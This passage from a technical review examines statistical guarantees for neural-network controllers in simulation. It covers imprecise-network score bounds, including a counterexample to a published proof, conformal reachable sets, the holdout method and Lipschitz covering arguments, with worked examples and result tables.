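Dutta and colleagues also allow for an evaluator who does not know the distribution of the score given the initial state, for example because the sensor noise could follow several distributions. They replace each expectation in the loss with its highest value over all the conditional distributions considered.

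At the minimum, the balance between the squared term and the width penalty now involves only the distribution with the highest mean *squared* overshoot. That distribution has a mean overshoot of β/2. The published proof then uses β/2 as the highest mean overshoot across the distributions, but another distribution can have a higher mean overshoot even if its mean square is lower.

The following counterexample is new here and does not come from Dutta and colleagues. Let β = 0.02 and λ = 20, so that the allowance is 0.4, and suppose that the score follows one of two distributions:

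- Under distribution A, y is 10 with probability 0.001 and −1 otherwise.
- Under distribution B, y is 0.5 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise.

For U between −1 and 0.5, the part of the worst-case loss that depends on U is

max{ 0.001(10 − U)², 0.3(0.5 − U)² } + 0.02U.

At U = 0, the mean squared overshoot is 0.1 under A and 0.075 under B, so A determines the maximum. The slope of the loss there is −0.002 × 10 + 0.02 = 0, and the loss is convex in U, so U = 0 is the global minimum. The best L is close to −0.99, which is below U, as the interval requires.

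| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared overshoot above U = 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Mean overshoot above U = 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a score above 0.4 | 0.1% | 30% |

The mean overshoot is β/2 under A, as the proof requires, but fifteen times that under B. The theorem allows the score to leave the enlarged interval in at most 5 per cent of cases, but under B it does so in 30 per cent. The example meets the theorem's conditions, since Dutta and colleagues note that a finite set of distributions is enough. Reversing all the signs turns the example into a safety problem, in which the evaluator certifies a score of at least −0.4 for a controller that scores −0.5 in 30 per cent of runs.

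Applying Markov's inequality to the squared overshoot repairs this step. If V is the highest mean squared overshoot across the distributions, the overshoot reaches t with probability at most V/t². An allowance of √(2λV) then limits the misses on each side to 1/(2λ). In the counterexample V is 0.1, so the allowance has to be 2 instead of 0.4. The evaluator would still have to find V, but the simulator produces runs from only one of the possible distributions.

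### The family of distributions

The theorem is also meant to cover many distributions of initial states. Dutta and colleagues start from a mixture P of uniform distributions over the explored regions and define the family as all distributions of the form

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and Q is any distribution over initial states. In other words, a share 1 − α of all starts comes from P, and the remaining share can come from anywhere. Statisticians call this a contaminated class and use it to study how methods cope with a fraction of bad data.

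The proof treats these distributions the same way as the conditional ones. It takes the distribution of initial states with the highest total loss and assumes that it also has the highest mean overshoot. But the total loss includes the squared terms and the width penalty, so the distribution with the highest mean overshoot can again be a different one.

The family guarantee can also fail simply because one initial state scores below ε. Suppose the simulator has no randomness and x* is such a state. Q may place all its probability on x*, and the score then falls below ε with probability at least α. The guarantee allows at most 1/λ, so if α exceeds 1/λ (5 per cent for λ = 20), one such state anywhere in the range makes it false. For these values of α, the family guarantee is therefore as strong as a guarantee for every initial state.

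The theorem appears to exclude this case only because it assumes that the networks minimise the worst-case loss over the family. That family includes the Q concentrated on x*, so networks that satisfied the assumption would have to be accurate at x*. But finitely many runs cannot establish accuracy at every initial state without further assumptions.

For smaller values of α, a family guarantee is achievable, and it follows from a guarantee for P alone. Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, give the highest probability that any member of a contaminated class assigns to an event. If the event is possible and has probability p under P, this highest probability is

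(1 − α)p + α.

Taking the event to be a score below ε, the family guarantee holds if this expression is at most 1/λ, which means

p ≤ (1/λ − α)/(1 − α).

With λ = 20 and α = 0.03, p can be at most 2.06 per cent. By the failure-free formula, 144 independent runs from P, all scoring at least ε, establish this bound with 95 per cent confidence. As α approaches 5 per cent, the largest permitted p shrinks to zero and the number of runs needed grows without limit.

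### Tests on ten simulated robots

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on ten standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks range from a pendulum on a cart, with 4 numbers in its initial state, to a humanoid with 47. The controllers had been trained by reinforcement learning, and each run was deterministic once the initial state was set. The team fixed λ at 20, for a target of 95 per cent, and tried three values of β.

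The score was the average reward per time step until the run ended. It measures performance, so a score below zero does not mean a safety violation. Averaging can also hide an early failure, because a robot that earns one point per step until it falls scores about one whether it falls after ten steps or a thousand.

Dutta and colleagues checked each guaranteed score ε by simulating runs from 20,000 initial states drawn uniformly from the whole range. In all 30 combinations of task and β, at least 99.1 per cent of the runs scored above ε, well over the target.

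The guaranteed scores varied widely. For the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, ε was 3.97 with β = 0.0001 and 9.1 with β = 0.001. The larger β adds 0.018 to the allowance, which lowers ε, so the rise came from the trained networks. At least 99.8 per cent of test runs scored above 9.1, so 3.97 was very cautious.

### Interval sizes

Dutta and colleagues compared the intervals with those from standard conformal prediction and from robust conformal prediction, which widens the interval to allow for a limited distribution shift. The table gives the results they presented at the conference for initial states drawn uniformly from the whole range. Each cell shows the coverage, then the interval's size in units of average reward. They tested two versions of robust conformal prediction, and the table includes the one that allows for the larger shift.

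| Task | Inputs | Standard conformal | Robust conformal | Imprecise network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 100%, 0.0012 | 99%, 0.0012 | 100%, 0.042 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 6 | 94%, 0.0067 | 99%, 0.0088 | 100%, 0.051 |
| Reacher | 8 | 91%, 0.033 | 99%, 0.042 | 100%, 0.085 |
| Swimmer | 10 | 92%, 0.0028 | 98%, 0.0090 | 100%, 0.050 |
| Hopper | 12 | 97%, 2.9 | 99%, 3.3 | 100%, 2.5 |
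| Half-cheetah | 18 | 93%, 0.49 | 98%, 0.65 | 100%, 1.9 |
| Walker | 18 | 94%, 5.2 | 99%, 7.1 | 99%, 5.2 |
| Ant | 29 | 94%, 3.2 | 98%, 4.8 | 100%, 4.3 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 98%, 2.7 | 99%, 3.5 | 99%, 2.8 |
| Humanoid standing up | 47 | 95%, 143 | 99%, 297 | 99%, 305 |

Standard conformal prediction's coverage fell below the 95 per cent target on six tasks. Its coverage guarantee did not apply, because the calibration runs came from regions that active learning had chosen and the test runs did not. When the calibration and test distributions matched, coverage was 93 per cent on four tasks and at least 95 per cent on the others. A shortfall of two percentage points is normal with a single calibration set.

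The imprecise network gave narrower intervals than robust conformal prediction on the hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, with coverage at least as high. Its intervals were much wider on the small systems, and 35 times as wide on the inverted pendulum. Almost all of that extra width comes from the allowance. These results used β = 0.001, so the allowance adds 0.02 on each side, which accounts for 0.04 of the pendulum interval's total width of 0.042.

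A smaller β reduces the allowance, but it also weakens the penalty that keeps the networks close together. For the pendulum, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the allowance's contribution to the interval from 0.4 to 0.004, but the interval grew from 0.45 to 0.62.

### Computing time

On average, the verifier took a few seconds on the smallest systems and at most a few minutes on the others. Dutta and colleagues reported two sets of times and explained that a larger region takes longer to search. The averages in the two sets were 1.3 and 1.5 seconds for the inverted pendulum, 31 and 149 seconds for the humanoid, and 127 and 184 seconds for the ant.

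The number of inputs does not determine the time, since the ant has 29 inputs and the humanoid 47. The times also vary a lot between searches, with a standard deviation of 289 seconds around the ant's higher average. The experiments ran on a machine with 96 processor cores and 800 gigabytes of memory. The networks had only 100 units each, and the times would probably rise steeply for larger ones.

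### What the uniform tests leave unchecked

All 20,000 test runs came from the uniform distribution over the whole range. They provide good evidence about that distribution but almost none about the rest of the family, which includes distributions that concentrate on the worst states.

In 13 of the 30 combinations, involving six of the ten tasks, some test runs scored below ε. For the humanoid with β = 0.01, about 180 did. Because the simulations were deterministic, the initial state of each such run is an x* of the kind described above, so the family guarantee is false for these 13 combinations for every α above 5 per cent.

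It is also doubtful that the uniform distribution belongs to the family. Dutta and colleagues count it as a member, which is correct if P places all its weight on X₀ as a whole. But 20 of the 21 batches of training runs came from small boxes. If P reflects this, the boxes have probability at least 20/21 under P, so every member of the family must give them probability at least (1 − α) · 20/21.

According to Dutta and colleagues, the experiments set δ to half the range. If each box spans half the range in every direction, 20 boxes fill at most 0.5 per cent of the volume for a robot with 12 inputs. The uniform distribution then belongs to the family only if α is above 99 per cent. With 47 inputs, α would have to be almost exactly 100 per cent. The theorem explains the high coverage observed in the uniform tests only for a P that differs from the distribution of the training runs.

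### The limitations that the researchers state

In their conference talk, Dutta and colleagues named three limitations. The method is conservative, both in its coverage and in the size of its intervals. The set of distributions has "a quite particular shape". The evaluator also has to tune many parameters (α, β, λ, δ, and the size and number of the networks). In the paper, they add that they want to find ways of choosing runs that need fewer computationally intensive calls to the verifier.

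They say the method's strengths include coping with dozens of inputs and making no assumptions about the system's dynamics or the score. The experiments support the claim about inputs for the search and the verification. The claim about assumptions is harder to accept. The evaluator need not assume that the score is smooth, but the proof assumes that training has minimised the expected loss, which nobody can check from the training runs.

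### The same number of runs without a surrogate

A much simpler method makes a useful comparison. Suppose that the evaluator draws 4,200 initial states independently from one distribution, simulates them and reports the lowest score, m. By the bound on the lowest observed score, a new run from that distribution scores at least m with probability at least 99.93 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The calculation is

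1 − 0.05^(1/4,200) = 0.000713.

The imprecise network uses the same number of runs and has a target of 95 per cent. The simpler method needs no networks, no verifier and no assumption about training.

It also provides a family guarantee. With p = 0.000713 and λ = 20, the formula for contaminated classes allows any α up to 4.93 per cent around the distribution that the evaluator sampled. If the simulator has no randomness, no method can go beyond 5 per cent without showing that every initial state scores at least m.

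The 20,000 test runs provide still stronger evidence. If all of them score above a fixed ε, the probability of a lower score under the uniform distribution is at most 0.015 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Even for the humanoid with about 180 low scores, the upper bound is only about 1 per cent. The best-supported guarantee for the uniform distribution in these experiments therefore comes from the test runs, which Dutta and colleagues made to check their method and which were almost five times as numerous as the training runs.

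An imprecise network still gives an interval at every state in the range, which the lowest score does not. The evaluator can use these intervals to look for weak spots or to warn an operator before a run that is likely to go badly. To turn the intervals into a guarantee, the evaluator needs to measure the surrogate error in a way that does not depend on how well the training went.

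## Reachable sets with a separately measured error

Conformal prediction measures the surrogate error on runs that played no part in training, so its guarantee holds even if the training went badly. In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues combined it with a neural network verifier in four steps:

1. Simulate random initial states and train a surrogate network to predict the whole trajectory from the initial state.
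2. Use the verifier to compute a set that contains every trajectory the surrogate predicts from X₀.
3. Measure the surrogate's error on fresh calibration runs.
4. Enlarge the set from step 2 by that error.

The enlarged set contains a new trajectory with a stated probability. It is a statistical substitute for the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from X₀ within a given time. If the enlarged set contains no collision state, a new run is safe with at least that probability.

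### Predicting a whole trajectory

Suppose a run of the braking car lasts 50 steps of 0.1 seconds. The surrogate then has two inputs, the starting gap and speed, and 100 outputs, the gap and speed after each step. A smaller network could predict a single step and use its output as the next input, but its errors would build up along the run. Predicting all the steps at once avoids this but makes training slower. Hashemi and colleagues also penalise a large Lipschitz constant during training, because a surrogate whose outputs change sharply with its inputs can make the final bounds too wide to be useful.

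Their verifier, NNV, has a slow exact mode and a faster approximate mode, which they tighten by dividing X₀ into smaller parts.

### One error for 100 predictions

The surrogate error now has 100 components, and a guarantee for the trajectory needs all of them to stay within their limits in the same run. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) presented an earlier version of the method, which calibrated each component separately and added up the failure probabilities. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each component may fail in only 0.05 per cent of runs. Conformal prediction then needs at least 1,999 calibration runs instead of 19, and each limit comes from the extreme tail of the errors. The sum also overstates the chance of failure, because a run with a poor prediction at one step usually has a poor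 one at the next, and the sum counts both.

The 2024 method reduces each run to a single number, the largest scaled error:

R = max over j of |x_j − F_j(x₀)| / c_j.

Here x_j is a component of the simulated trajectory, F_j(x₀) is the surrogate's prediction of it, and c_j is a scale in that component's own units. The scales make metres comparable with metres per second, and small errors early in a run comparable with larger ones later. For three of the braking car's 100 components, the calculation might look like this:

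| | Gap after 1 s | Gap after 4 s | Speed after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale c_j | 0.1 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| Error in one run | 0.08 m | 1.2 m | 0.3 m/s |
| Scaled error | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Limit if q = 1.5 | 0.15 m | 1.5 m | 0.75 m/s |

If no other component has a larger scaled error, R is 1.2 for this run. Conformal prediction applied to R gives a value q that R exceeds on a new run with probability at most ε. When R is at most q, the error in each component j is at most q·c_j. These bounds therefore hold together over the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − ε, without adding separate failure probabilities.

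The difference is greatest for long runs and high coverage. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, 100 time steps and a coverage target of 99.99 per cent, Hashemi and colleagues calculate that the earlier method needs at least 24 million calibration runs. The method that uses the largest scaled error needs about 10,000.

### Training on a quantile of the error

Surrogates usually learn by minimising the mean squared error, but the size of the enlarged set depends on q, a high quantile of the error. A surrogate with a lower mean squared error can have a larger q. Suppose one surrogate is wrong by 1 metre in every run, while another is wrong by 0.5 metres in 90 per cent of runs and by 2.5 metres in the rest. The second has the lower mean squared error, 0.85 against 1, but its 95th percentile error is 2.5 metres, compared with 1 metre for the first.

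Hashemi and colleagues therefore train on the quantile itself. They add a trainable number q̂ and, for a target of 95 per cent, charge each training run

0.95·max(R − q̂, 0) + 0.05·max(q̂ − R, 0).

Raising q̂ slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 times the increase for each run above q̂, and adds 0.05 times the increase for each run below it. The two effects balance when 5 per cent of the runs lie above q̂, so minimising this loss moves q̂ to the 95th percentile. A second term, q̂ multiplied by the sum of all the scales c_j, penalises the total width of the limits. Training adjusts the network's weights, the scales and q̂ together. Without the sum, it could make q̂ arbitrarily small by inflating the scales.

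On a system with two state variables, the surrogate trained this way gave a visibly tighter set than one trained on the mean square. After training, a further batch of runs is used to reduce the scales where possible. Each component's new scale is the largest ratio of its error to R in that batch, which is the smallest scale that leaves R unchanged in all those runs.

The number q̂ comes from the training runs, so it has no guarantee. The evaluator has to freeze the network and the scales and compute q from calibration runs.

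### Why the enlarged set contains a new trajectory

Assume that the calibration runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution P, and that all its initial states lie in X₀. The proof has four steps:

1. *Statistical.* By the coverage of conformal prediction, the new run satisfies R ≤ q with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. *Arithmetic.* If R ≤ q, the simulated trajectory equals the surrogate's prediction F(x₀) plus an error vector e, where |e_j| ≤ q·c_j for every j. The vector e therefore lies in a box B with these half-widths.
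3. *Exhaustive.* The verifier has proved that its set S contains F(x₀) for every x₀ in X₀, and so for the initial state of the new run.
4. *Conclusion.* The trajectory is the sum of a point in S and a point in B, so it lies in the enlarged set S ⊕ B, which contains all such sums. This happens whenever R ≤ q, so it has probability at least 1 − ε.

Only the first step is probabilistic. The proof does not assume that the surrogate fits well, because a poor fit increases q and so enlarges the box. The proof also holds if an approximate verifier makes S larger than necessary, but not if the verifier wrongly leaves out some predictions.

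Even with the exhaustive step, the result is not guaranteed for every initial state. The runs with R > q can all start in one corner of X₀, and the verifier cannot detect this because it analyses only the surrogate.

The first step needs fresh calibration runs. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an alternative for a car's hydraulic brake unit, treated as a black box. A network with 16 hidden units learns to predict the brake pressure from the previous ten measured and requested pressures. The method then adds uncertainty to the network's constants until the reachable sets contain every recorded pressure. The evaluator can use these sets for verification, but because they are built to contain the recorded pressures, they give no probability of containing the pressures in a new run without a further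 argument.

### The braking car

Suppose the verifier proves that the surrogate never predicts a gap below 2 metres, for any initial state or time step. With ε = 0.05, the calibration runs give an error limit of at most 1.5 metres for every gap. Then, with probability at least 95 per cent, a new run from P keeps a gap of at least 0.5 metres, so the car is safe.

If the limit is 2.5 metres instead, the enlarged set reaches down to −0.5 metres and includes collisions. This result is inconclusive, because the simulated car may never collide. The evaluator can train a better surrogate and calibrate it on new runs.

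Conformal prediction requires the evaluator to fix ε before looking at the errors, so Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, warn against lowering the coverage until the limit falls below 2 metres. Because the verifier fixed the 2 metres in advance, the evaluator can instead count the calibration runs in which the surrogate overestimates the gap by more than that. If there are 3 among 99, the Clopper–Pearson bound limits the probability of such an error to 7.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Dietrich and colleagues show that conformal prediction can also allow for choosing ε after seeing the errors, by dividing the permitted risk of 5 per cent among all 100 possible counts, but in this example the bound rises to 13.3 per cent.

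Counting works for any set that the evaluator fixed before drawing the test runs, whether or not it came from a surrogate. This is called the holdout method. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) found that it gave much sharper bounds than existing methods on several examples and needed fewer runs.

The evaluator can check a single safety requirement without a reachable set. If none of the 99 calibration runs ends in a collision, the failure-free formula gives an upper bound of 3 per cent on the probability of a collision, with 95 per cent confidence. The enlarged set is more useful when the requirement may change. The guaranteed probability that a new run stays inside the set is also the probability that it avoids all the regions outside at once. The evaluator can therefore check a different obstacle position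 or a speed limit at a particular moment without more simulation, as long as the change does not affect how the controller behaves.

### Tests on three systems

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on systems whose equations they knew but used only as simulators, with random noise. In three tests, the calibration runs and the new runs came from the same distribution:

| System | State variables | Steps | Training runs | Calibration runs | Target | Runs inside the enlarged set | Runs with R ≤ q |
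|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic motion | 2 | 50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 95% | 96.31% | 95.05% |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 100 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.99% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 50 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

Adjusting the scales took another 2,000 to 50,000 runs per system. The second-to-last column comes from 10,000 test runs and the last from 300,000. More runs stay inside the set than satisfy R ≤ q, because a trajectory that is far from its own prediction may still be close to the prediction for another initial state.

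The sizes of these sets appear only in plots. In the oscillator test, the set was larger when Hashemi and colleagues did not adjust the scales. The oscillator is unstable, and its initial states came from a square only 0.005 wide.

The quadcopter, steered by a neural network, is the hardest of the three tests. A surrogate with 1,200 outputs was impractical to train, so the team trained one on every second time step and interpolated the steps in between. Training took about two hours, and verification in approximate mode took under three minutes. Only six of the 12 state variables had a range of starting values, since the angles and rotation rates all began at zero.

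A target of 99.99 per cent also leaves little margin for an unlucky calibration set. With 20,000 calibration runs, q is the second largest value of R, and there is a 41 per cent chance that R will exceed q in more than 0.01 per cent of new runs. With 95 per cent confidence, R will exceed q in at most 0.024 per cent of new runs.

### Smaller networks and tilted boxes

One large network for the whole trajectory becomes impractical as runs get longer. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) divides the run into segments and trains a small network for each. Every network takes the original initial state as input, so errors still do not build up from one segment to the next. Small networks also make the verifier's exact mode feasible, unless the set of initial states is large and high-dimensional.

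The second change is to tilt and recentre the box to fit the errors. The original method centres the box on zero error, with its sides parallel to the state axes. In the braking example, a surrogate that underestimates the speed will tend to overestimate the gap, so the errors lie along a slanted line and an upright box around them is mostly empty. PCA-DDReach aligns the box with the directions in which the errors vary most, which it finds by principal component analysis. It also centres the box on the average error to correct for any constant bias in the surrogate.

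The box's centre, directions and scales come from the training runs. Fresh calibration runs then determine its size, because the surrogate and the box are already fitted to the training runs.

On the same quadcopter, 100 networks, each with 24 hidden units, gave a tighter reachable set than the single large network. A second quadcopter test covered 4,501 time steps, with 20,000 runs for training and 20,000 for calibration. To save time, Hashemi and colleagues trained networks for every tenth step and interpolated the rest. Interpolating does not weaken the guarantee, because calibration measures the error of the interpolated surrogate. The third test was a car powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 steps, with 10,000 runs for training and 10,000 for calibration. Hashemi and colleagues report no measured coverage for any of the three tests.

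The limits are still the same for every initial state. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the state space into regions and calibrates each one separately, since a camera image may be blurred only at high speed. In tests with a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car, the reachable sets were much smaller than those from limits that varied only with time. The method needs the equations of the controller and the vehicle, and uses conformal prediction only for the perception system's errors.

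### A guarantee for the set actually computed

Standard conformal coverage is an average over calibration sets, so the one enlarged set that the evaluator computes may cover less than the target. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for whole trajectories by using a higher-ranked error as the limit. With 100 calibration runs and both ε and δ at 5 per cent, the limit is the second largest scaled error instead of the fifth largest.

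When the calibration was repeated 1,000 times on a linear system with five state variables, the share of new runs within the limit fell below 95 per cent in 3.7 per cent of the repetitions, compared with 44.2 per cent for the standard rule. The stronger guarantee increased the volume of the final set by 39 per cent with 59 calibration runs, 27 per cent with 100, and 3 per cent with 5,000. The minimum of 59 runs does not depend on the length of the trajectory, because each run still gives only one scaled error.

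The surrogate here is a linear model fitted by least squares, so simple set arithmetic replaces the neural network verifier. For nonlinear systems, Huang and colleagues fit a separate linear model at each time step. The model takes the controller's commands as inputs, and the reachable set accounts for every command in a permitted range. An evaluator can therefore use the method on a black-box controller only if the simulator records the controller's commands.

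This design has an advantage when conditions change. Huang and colleagues compared it with two methods that calibrate the set on the states themselves. One measures how far each state lies outside the set of predictions, and the other fits a box around the recorded states. The table shows the average share of new trajectories that stayed inside each set:

| Test conditions | Calibrated on prediction error | Calibrated on distance from predictions | Box around recorded states |
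|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts only at the corners of X₀ | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| A different controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts with extreme constant commands | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |
| *Volume of the final set* | 0.0036 | 0.00062 | 0.00059 |

The first set has about six times the volume of the others, which in five dimensions makes it roughly 40 per cent wider in each direction. It keeps its coverage because, in a linear system, the effect of noise on the prediction error does not depend on the initial state or the commands. Only the error in the fitted model depends on them, and that error was small here. To guarantee coverage under any initial distribution and controller, the evaluator would need a bound on the model error for all permitted states and commands. Huang and colleagues leave deriving such a bound from data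 to future work.

### Using the checks to train a controller

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use similar checks while training a controller. Their algorithm, ReCORS, is for developers, who have the controller's weights but not the equations of its environment. It trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and command. In each round, it collects new runs, updates this network and adjusts the controller to earn more reward, keep the error limits narrow and keep the predicted states safe even at the edge of those limits. It starts with a short time horizon and gradually extends it.

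The final check uses 1,000 calibration runs and 2,000 further initial states. For each of these states, Ma and colleagues compute the predicted trajectory with its error limits and test whether it stays clear of all unsafe states. Sampling the initial states in this way replaces the exhaustive step over X₀ with a second statistical one. If a share v of the N initial states pass, their theorem puts the probability of a safe run at no less than

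(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − ε)·(1 − δ).

With the values they used, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is at most 82.9 per cent, even if all 2,000 states pass. Plain counting can give a much higher figure. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, the failure-free formula would give 99.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The theorem also assumes that the error limits hold with probability 1 − ε at every fixed initial state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over initial states. The proof does not cover a run if its initial state would fail the check, or if the run exceeds its error limits, which has probability at most ε on average. A simple repair is to add the probabilities of these two events, so that the bound subtracts ε instead of multiplying by (1 − ε). If all 2,000 states pass, the new bound is about 87 per cent, with δ now stated separately as the risk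 that the sample of initial states is unrepresentative.

The checks worked well as a training signal. On a task where a cart balances a pole, none of the five other training methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 time steps, while ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50. Some competing controllers for a simulated drone also had long guarantees, but only because they had learned to hover in place, which earned almost no reward.

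Ma and colleagues also compared limits based on the largest scaled error with limits from adding the failure probabilities of the separate time steps. The two methods mostly gave similar results, though adding was better on one drone task. Ma and colleagues attribute this to their trained systems having similar errors at all time steps. Using the largest scaled error therefore helps less for short runs at 90 per cent coverage than for the quadcopter at 99.99 per cent.

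### Adding active learning

The containment proof does not require randomly drawn training runs, although Hashemi and colleagues drew theirs at random. Once the evaluator has frozen the surrogate and the scales, R is a fixed function of the run, wherever the training data came from. Huang and colleagues make this explicit by proving their theorem for any given set of training data that is independent of the calibration runs.

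An evaluator can therefore choose the training runs by any rule, including one based on the width of an imprecise network, as long as the calibration runs are independent draws from P. After a failed proof, each new attempt needs a fresh calibration set and its own share of δ.

Chosen runs cannot invalidate the guarantee, but they may not make the set smaller. Suppose the surrogate predicts poorly only in a strip that contains 2 per cent of ordinary starts. With ε = 0.05, q already excludes the worst 5 per cent of runs, so better predictions in the strip hardly change q. If the network is small, concentrating its training on the strip could worsen its predictions elsewhere and increase q. The most useful runs are in regions that are both common under P and poorly predicted, and near the initial states where the verifier finds the smallest gap.

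### Assumptions compared with the imprecise network

| | Enlarged reachable set | Imprecise neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the guarantee | The whole trajectory | The score |
| Initial states | One stated distribution | A family of distributions |
| Assumption about training | None | Training minimises the expected loss |
| Source of the error allowance | Errors on calibration runs | Two numbers that the evaluator chooses |
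| Extra runs after training | At least 19 for 95% coverage, or 59 for the particular set computed | None |

The finite-sample theorem for the enlarged set mainly requires independent runs from P, which the evaluator can control, whereas the imprecise network relies on an assumption about training that the evaluator can't control.

The enlarged set can also give a bound that holds for a family of distributions. In the quadcopter test, at most 0.024 per cent of runs from P exceed the error limits, with 95 per cent confidence. If 3 per cent of initial states come from any other distribution over X₀ and the rest from P, the share of runs that leave the set is at most 0.97 × 0.024 + 3, or about 3.02 per cent. This bound is below the 5 per cent that Dutta and colleagues aimed for and requires no assumption about training.

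## Guarantees for every initial state and their cost in runs

All the guarantees from fresh runs so far allow some initial states to fail. To exclude failures from the whole range, the evaluator has to know something about the states between the simulated ones. The simplest knowledge of this kind is a Lipschitz constant L for the score, which limits how fast the score can change:

|ψ(x) − ψ(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

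If a run from x scores above L·r, every state within distance r of x scores above zero, so a single run rules out failure throughout that neighbourhood. Once these neighbourhoods cover X₀, the guarantee holds for every initial state. It needs no confidence level, provided L is correct and the simulator is deterministic.

### Covering the range

Rescale each component of the initial state to run from 0 to 1, and measure distance by the largest difference in any component. The neighbourhood of a run is then a cube with sides of 2r. If L is 5 and the score is just above 0.5 everywhere, r is 0.1 and the cubes have sides of 0.2. Five of them fit along each side of the range, so d components need 5^d runs:

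| Components of the initial state | Runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 47 | 7 × 10³² |

At one second per run, ten components take 113 days. For 47 components, a simulator that completed a million runs per second would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ years.

Choosing the initial states better cannot reduce these numbers. There are 5^d points whose components each equal 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and no two of them fit in the same cube, so fewer than 5^d runs would leave at least one uncovered. Some score function with the same L would then match every run and still fall below zero at an uncovered point.

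Higher scores reduce the number of runs needed. If the run from the centre scores above 2.5, that run alone covers the whole range in any number of dimensions. With scores just above 1.25, two cubes per side are enough, but 47 components would still need 2⁴⁷ runs, or about 140 trillion.

In the braking example, the gap and the speed have different units, so two separate limits are more useful than a single L. Constant braking at 6 m/s² gives the score g − v²/12, which changes by 1 metre per metre of gap and by at most 4 metres per m/s of speed. An evaluator who knows these limits can prove the whole range safe with two runs, both from a gap of 75 metres. The run at 20 m/s scores 41.7 metres. Any state with a speed from 16 to 24 m/s differs from this run by at most 25 metres of gap and 4 m/s of speed. These differences can lower the score by at most 25 + 16 = 41 metres, so it stays positive.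 A run at 13 m/s covers the lower speeds in the same way.

The proof takes more runs when the limits are looser. If the evaluator can establish only 2 metres per metre and 8 metres per m/s, an even grid takes just over 700 runs, because the score near the worst corner is only about 2 metres. The evaluator can reduce this to 31 runs by starting with one run from the centre of the range and halving any cell whose score is too low to cover it. Each choice of run then depends on earlier results. This would bias a failure count, but it does not bias the proof, because a high enough score proves that the nearby states are safe however the evaluator chose the run.

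### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A Lipschitz constant, like the norm bound for a Gaussian process, rules out by assumption the controller that fails to brake only between 17.300 and 17.301 m/s. But the Lipschitz constant is easier to discuss with an engineer because it has units such as metres of stopping distance per m/s.

A vendor could compute a limit for the sealed controller and disclose only that number, which the evaluator could combine with physical limits on the machine. However, the limits multiply over time. If one time step can stretch the distance between two states by 10 per cent, 50 steps can stretch it by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that upper bounds on a neural network's Lipschitz constant can take a lot of computation or be far too high.

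The alternative is to estimate L from runs, for example as the steepest slope between any two of them. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses such an estimate for the system's dynamics and calls it a lower bound, whereas the covering argument needs an upper bound. Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, consider it reasonable to assume that L is known because many methods can estimate it from data. Liu and colleagues object that such estimates are generally not valid upper bounds. They are right, because the estimate misses any steep dip that no run has reached. A covering proof that uses an estimated L is therefore no more certain than the estimate, even though it gives no probability of error.

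For some controllers, no finite L exists. One example is a controller that checks the gap every 0.1 seconds and brakes fully once the gap falls below a threshold. If two runs at 20 m/s start with gaps just below and just above the threshold, the car in the second run brakes one step later and stops 2 metres further on, however small the difference between the gaps. The evaluator could allow for this jump by subtracting 2 metres from every score, but only if the evaluator knows the size of the largest jump. Contacts cause the same problem. Starting a walking robot a millimetre further back may make its foot land just short of a step, so that it falls instead of walking on.

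### Sensitivity learned from simulations

DryVR, a verification tool for cars, estimates the sensitivity from runs. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017) treat the simulator as a black box but assume that the evaluator knows which driving modes the car can enter, such as cruising or emergency braking, and when the car can switch between them. This knowledge avoids jumps at the switches between modes, but not jumps caused by unknown switching inside a learned controller.

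Within a mode, DryVR looks for two numbers, K and γ, such that any two trajectories satisfy

distance at time t ≤ K·e^(γt) · distance at the start.

It finds them and uses them as follows:

1. Simulate trajectories from random initial states.
2. For each pair of trajectories and each time t, compute the logarithm of the factor by which their distance has changed.
3. Use linear programming to find the line ln K + γt that lies above all these values and is lowest at the end of the run.
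4. Simulate one trajectory from the centre of the set of initial states and enlarge it by the bound, which gives a tube around it.
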